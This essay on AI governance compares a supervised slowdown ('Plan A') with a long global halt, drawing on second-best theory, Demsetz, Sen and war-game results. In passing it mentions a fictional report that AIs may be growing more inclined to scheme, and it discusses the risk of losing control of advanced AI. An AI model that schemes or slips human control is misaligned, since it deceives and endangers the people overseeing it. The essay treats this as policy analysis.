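Kokotajlo's war games show how much difficulty the assumption can leave out. He told 80,000 Hours that his team has run about a hundred, and that in about ten the players started from an informal agreement between the United States and China to attempt something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average, though a couple still ended horribly. But such an agreement is very hard to get. He and his co-authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent.

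To see how this affects a campaigner, suppose, using invented numbers, that governments have a 5 percent chance of attempting a long halt and would succeed 40 percent of the time if they did. They have a 50 percent chance of attempting to track all advanced chips and would succeed 80 percent of the time. By Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's second test, the halt is half as feasible as the tracking. But the halt's overall chance of success is 2 percent, a twentieth of the 40 percent chance for tracking.

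Which policy to campaign for depends on how much difference the campaign would make, so neither comparison settles the choice. If a campaign for either policy raised the chance of an attempt by 5 percentage points, it would add 2 points to the chance of a halt or 4 points to the chance of chip tracking. The halt would then be the better cause if it would do more than twice as much good as chip tracking, and its supporters certainly believe it would.

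### When half the ideal is worse

In standard economic theory, an economy does as well as it can when a set of conditions all hold, such as every industry charging a price equal to the cost of producing one more unit. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer the best available policy and may make things worse.

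A common illustration is a monopoly that pollutes a river. It charges too much and therefore sells too little, which also limits the pollution. If a regulator breaks it up, prices fall, and both output and pollution rise. If nobody can control the pollution, the harm to the river may exceed the benefit to customers, because the monopoly's high prices were partly making up for its pollution. Estlund's example is that steak sauce is good with steak, but not necessarily without it.

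A careful AI developer that stops alone may be in this position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if the careful developer builds the first superintelligence and 50 percent if its careless rival does. If both continue, the careful developer has a 60 percent chance of building it first. If both stop, other projects still pose a risk of, say, 5 percent.

| | Careless rival continues | Careless rival stops |
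|---|---|---|
| Careful developer continues | 32% | 20% |
| Careful developer stops | 50% | 5% |

Stopping lowers the risk by 15 points if the careful developer's rival also stops, but raises it by 18 points if the rival carries on. The careful developer should therefore stop only if it thinks its rival is more than about 55 percent likely to stop.

The conclusion depends on what the careless rival does when it is left alone. Without a competitor just behind it, the rival might slow down and take more precautions. If its risk fell to 30 percent, stopping would be slightly better than continuing, even if the rival never stopped. Lipsey and Lancaster's result shows only that partial progress towards an ideal can do harm, so someone has to check whether it would in a given case. Companies have a motive to skip the check, because each can tell itself that it is the careful one, and if they all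 do this, they will all continue.

The people behind Plan A worry about second-best problems too. One of the scenario's authors writes in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that a slowdown could be worse than nothing if it came too early or governments managed it badly. It might use up the political will for a better one, or cost the leading developers their lead. The author gives these chances of a "great future":

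- 95 percent if governments carry out a ten-year version of Plan A well
- 50 percent with a crude ten-year limit on computing power that makes no exception for safety research
- 20 percent with no slowdown

The author therefore expects even a crude slowdown to help a great deal on average. On these figures, it gains 30 of the 75 points that Plan A would gain. The second-best problem is a reason to plan for cases in which a slowdown backfires, but only a weak reason to prefer the race.

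Plan A has a second-best problem of its own. It allows the world to build far more chips while holding back the software that would use them to improve AI very quickly. Forethought notes that a government or company that broke the deal could use all the forbidden techniques almost at once. It might have a superintelligence within a week, and anyone who feared this would be tempted to move first. The extra chips make up for the inefficiency of safer designs while the deal holds, but become dangerous as soon as it fails.

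Kokotajlo says he would also be very happy with a variant that bans new data centres and allows more progress in algorithms. He prefers the original because governments can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm.

### Real alternatives

Harold Demsetz objected in 1969 to what he called the "nirvana approach" to economic policy, in which people compare an existing arrangement with an ideal one and treat any difference as a reason for the government to step in. He was responding to Kenneth Arrow's argument that free markets invest too little in invention. Demsetz replied that even if markets fall short of the ideal, a government agency might do worse. He wanted economists to compare achievable arrangements with each other.

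If he is right, we should compare the race among AI companies with a treaty run by the governments we actually have. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion did this in a short story about Plan A. In the story, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training technique. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worried that an ocean data centre was harming fish. By the time the regulator starts to investigate, several other companies have copied the technique. A report then suggests that AIs may be getting more inclined to scheme, but the president is busy with a war and an environmental conference.

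The story's author concluded that governments probably couldn't slow progress in algorithms by more than a factor of two, but could control physical things like chips and the machines that make them. We can judge which of these two policies bad governments would handle better without imagining an ideal civilization.

Demsetz's objection applies equally to people who reject a treaty because countries might cheat. They are comparing it with a perfect treaty, when the real alternative at present is a race with a voluntary accord. The objection also makes it reasonable to ask what would happen if people *tried* to carry out Plan A, as *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* does. Its author expects the attempt to miss some of the planners' goals.

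Demsetz's approach works poorly for new institutions because they have no record to compare. International nuclear inspectors would have seemed fanciful in 1940, and anyone who considered only existing arrangements would never have proposed them.

Amartya Sen went further in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), arguing that we don't need to know what a perfectly just society looks like to see that one policy is more just than another. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help us compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley. Similarly, we can judge whether Anthropic should wait 14 days or 90 before using a new model to help build the next one without deciding whether a wiser civilization would wait for a century.

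Sen also argued that the option most like the ideal need not be the best one. Someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is. This is close to Lipsey and Lancaster's point, and it counts against any policy whose main attraction is that it resembles what dath ilan would do.

The comparison with mountains is misleading in one way, because one step in AI policy can rule out another, whereas measuring Kilimanjaro doesn't make Everest harder to climb. Building a vast number of chips under Plan A, for example, will make a long halt harder to enforce if the world later decides it needs one. So people who compare only the next steps may choose one that seems slightly better today and regret it.

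### Professor Procrastinate

The failures discussed so far have mostly been other people's, but Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) asked what someone should do about their own. In their example, which Estlund retells, Professor Procrastinate has a duty to accept an invitation to review a book and to write the review. He is able to write it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never finish.

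Jackson and Pargetter think he should decline. They also think he ought to accept *and* write the review, and they deny that this is a contradiction. In their view, the claim that he ought to do both doesn't imply that he ought to accept, because accepting is worth doing only if he also writes the review. Their opponents reply that he is able to write the review, so he should accept and then write it. Otherwise, they argue, his laziness would release him from an obligation that a more diligent person would have.

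A government that would sign a halt and then lose interest is in the same position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if a halt holds, 30 percent if nobody attempts one, and 20 percent if a halt collapses and the race resumes with better technology. The government should sign if the halt has more than a one-in-six chance of holding. If the chance of a good outcome after a collapse were only 5 percent, the halt would need more than a one-in-three chance.

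Planning around likely failures seems right when the failures are someone else's. A president who signs a treaty can't control whether later presidents keep it, so he should plan around what they are likely to do. This reasoning is more suspect when people apply it to themselves. A company that refuses to promise a pause because it expects to break the promise may be predicting correctly, but whether it keeps the promise is up to the company.

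The professor also has options that the example leaves out, such as accepting with a co-author or paying the journal a deposit that he loses if he is late. Similarly, under Plan A, America would put its new data centres in Mongolia, near China, and China would put its own in Canada, near America. Neither could defend its centres there, so if the deal broke down, each would be expected to destroy its own rather than let the other side seize them. Future leaders would then gain less by leaving the deal. If arrangements like this work, a government that knows it is unreliable can make a promise that it is more likely to keep.

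### What the ideal is still good for

None of these arguments shows that ideals are useless. One reply is that an ideal can set a direction even if nobody expects to reach it. A member of METR's staff, writing on Planned Obsolescence, describes studying the risk of losing control of AI at several leading companies. METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific risk, which ruled out open-ended requests like "describe your training process in detail". The companies could then remove information from the results. In one exercise, one METR employee withheld from his own manager what he had learned for three weeks.

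The research transparency that Plan A calls for would let outsiders examine AI research directly. The METR writer expects only a more limited system of outside audits, but uses the ideal to identify what such a system would lack. A comparison with real inspections, such as those of nuclear plants, might have revealed some of the same gaps, and Sen might say it would have revealed them all. But nuclear inspectors already know roughly what to look for, and people studying AI often don't.

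Comparing decisions with an ideal can also expose excuses. In one of Kokotajlo's war games, the AIs at several companies warned that they didn't think they could align the next generation and recommended a pause. The players acting as chief executives told them to go faster, because otherwise their rivals would win. Each executive could have stopped his own company. Asking what a more careful executive would have done makes clear that going faster was a choice, although it doesn't show that stopping alone would have helped.

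The most important reply is that proposing an ideal can change what is feasible. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Kokotajlo, who thinks it is worth recommending what would be good even to people who probably won't listen. He told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible once AI has changed the world. In many of his war games, leaders let things get out of hand and then suddenly decided to shut everything down, usually too late. A plan worked out in advance might save them time.

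Hamlin suggests that when something desirable is out of reach only because nobody knows how to do it, that may be a reason to do the research. Space flight, for example, was always compatible with the laws of nature, but in the early twentieth century nobody yet knew how to achieve it. Equipment for checking what rival data centres are doing is a good present-day example, and people who want a halt and people who want Plan A both have a reason to develop it now.

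But an ideal is a poor guide to the order of steps. Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, although Plan A is built around a deal between the two countries. He would start with smaller measures, such as requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, which would leave less for building better AI. His goal hasn't changed, but he arrived at this order by thinking about actual governments.

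### A long halt or Plan A

Since 2025, supporters of a long global halt and supporters of slower, supervised development have argued over whose ideal is right. *AI 2040* calls the halt Plan S, for shutdown. It favors a version that stops progress for at least three to five years, but some supporters want more than 25. Many of them would use the time to make people more intelligent, so that smarter and perhaps wiser people could decide what to do about AI.

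The two plans have a lot in common. Plan A also begins with a pause, of about a year, and governments could turn to human enhancement if AIs can't help with alignment. The treaty that MIRI favours would create an international body that could later allow development to resume. One supporter of a halt describes it as Plan A followed by two or three more steps.

The most important remaining disagreement about alignment itself is whether an AI can be clever enough to do useful alignment research and still be safe to use. Plan A assumes that expert-level AIs can be both. Its opponents think any AI that could do the hard parts of the research would already be too dangerous to trust, and that current AIs aren't good at the parts that are holding the research back.

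They also disagree about how far there is to go. One supporter of enhancement thinks we could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. If so, we should leave the decision to wiser people, because it can't be reversed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that research done during an early halt might not carry over to later systems. If people had stopped before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, they would have had to throw away most of their safety work. This is a strong objection to a halt spent on experiments with current AIs, but a weaker one to a halt spent on general theory or on making people smarter.

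Even a treaty that was certain to last wouldn't settle any of this, because it wouldn't make an expert-level AI more trustworthy.

Other disagreements are about how long a treaty would last. One of Plan A's authors estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6.7 percent a year, and a deal would have a 6 percent chance of surviving for 40 years, compared with 67 percent if the risk were 1 percent a year. Another estimate from the same team puts the risk over the first five years at 35 to 40 percent. Together, these estimates imply that a deal that survived five years would have about a 20 percent chance of failing in the next five. If the risk kept falling like that, a long halt would be more realistic than the constant rate suggests.

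Some supporters of a halt want its effects to outlast the treaty. They would destroy the factories that make advanced chips and the machines that equip them, and break up the teams that know how to build them. One supporter expects rebuilding everything and training leading AIs again would take 10 to 20 years, even if every country started racing the day the treaty ended. One of *AI 2040*'s authors replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be far more powerful in a world where nobody else had many. The supporter answered that chips tend to break after about five years, and that spies would probably find the project.

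Supporters of a halt also say that a simple rule against training new AIs would be easier to agree on and enforce than Plan A, under which governments must keep deciding which new systems are safe. Kokotajlo guesses that Plan A would be more feasible and more stable, but says he might switch to supporting a halt if that turned out to be wrong. One of his co-authors on the scenario would consider the two plans about equally good, or the halt possibly better, if the deal were very unlikely to fail.

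The case for human enhancement depends on both questions, because enhancement is most valuable if alignment is too hard for us and our AIs, and it needs a treaty that lasts for decades. A researcher who once argued that gene editing could make adults much more intelligent now calls that argument far too optimistic. He thinks editing embryos is quite likely to work within the next couple of decades, but the children would then need another twenty years or more to become researchers.

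The table sets out roughly which plan looks better, depending on the answers to the two main questions.

| | The treaty would last for generations | The treaty would probably fail within a decade or so |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AIs can safely do much of the research | Either plan could work, and Plan A brings the benefits of AI sooner | Plan A, because it gets more research done before the deal fails |
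| They can't | A long halt, probably with human enhancement | Neither plan works well, though destroying chip factories might buy some time |

People in the same square can still disagree about other things, such as how bad it would be if China built the first superintelligence, or how much it matters that cures for diseases would arrive decades later.

Supporters of Plan A and supporters of a long halt can agree on the next steps without agreeing about the table. Both plans need governments to find the world's advanced chips, check what people are doing with them, and pause the fastest development. The plans diverge after that first pause, when Plan A's governments let companies build many more data centres, while supporters of a long halt would close the chip factories.
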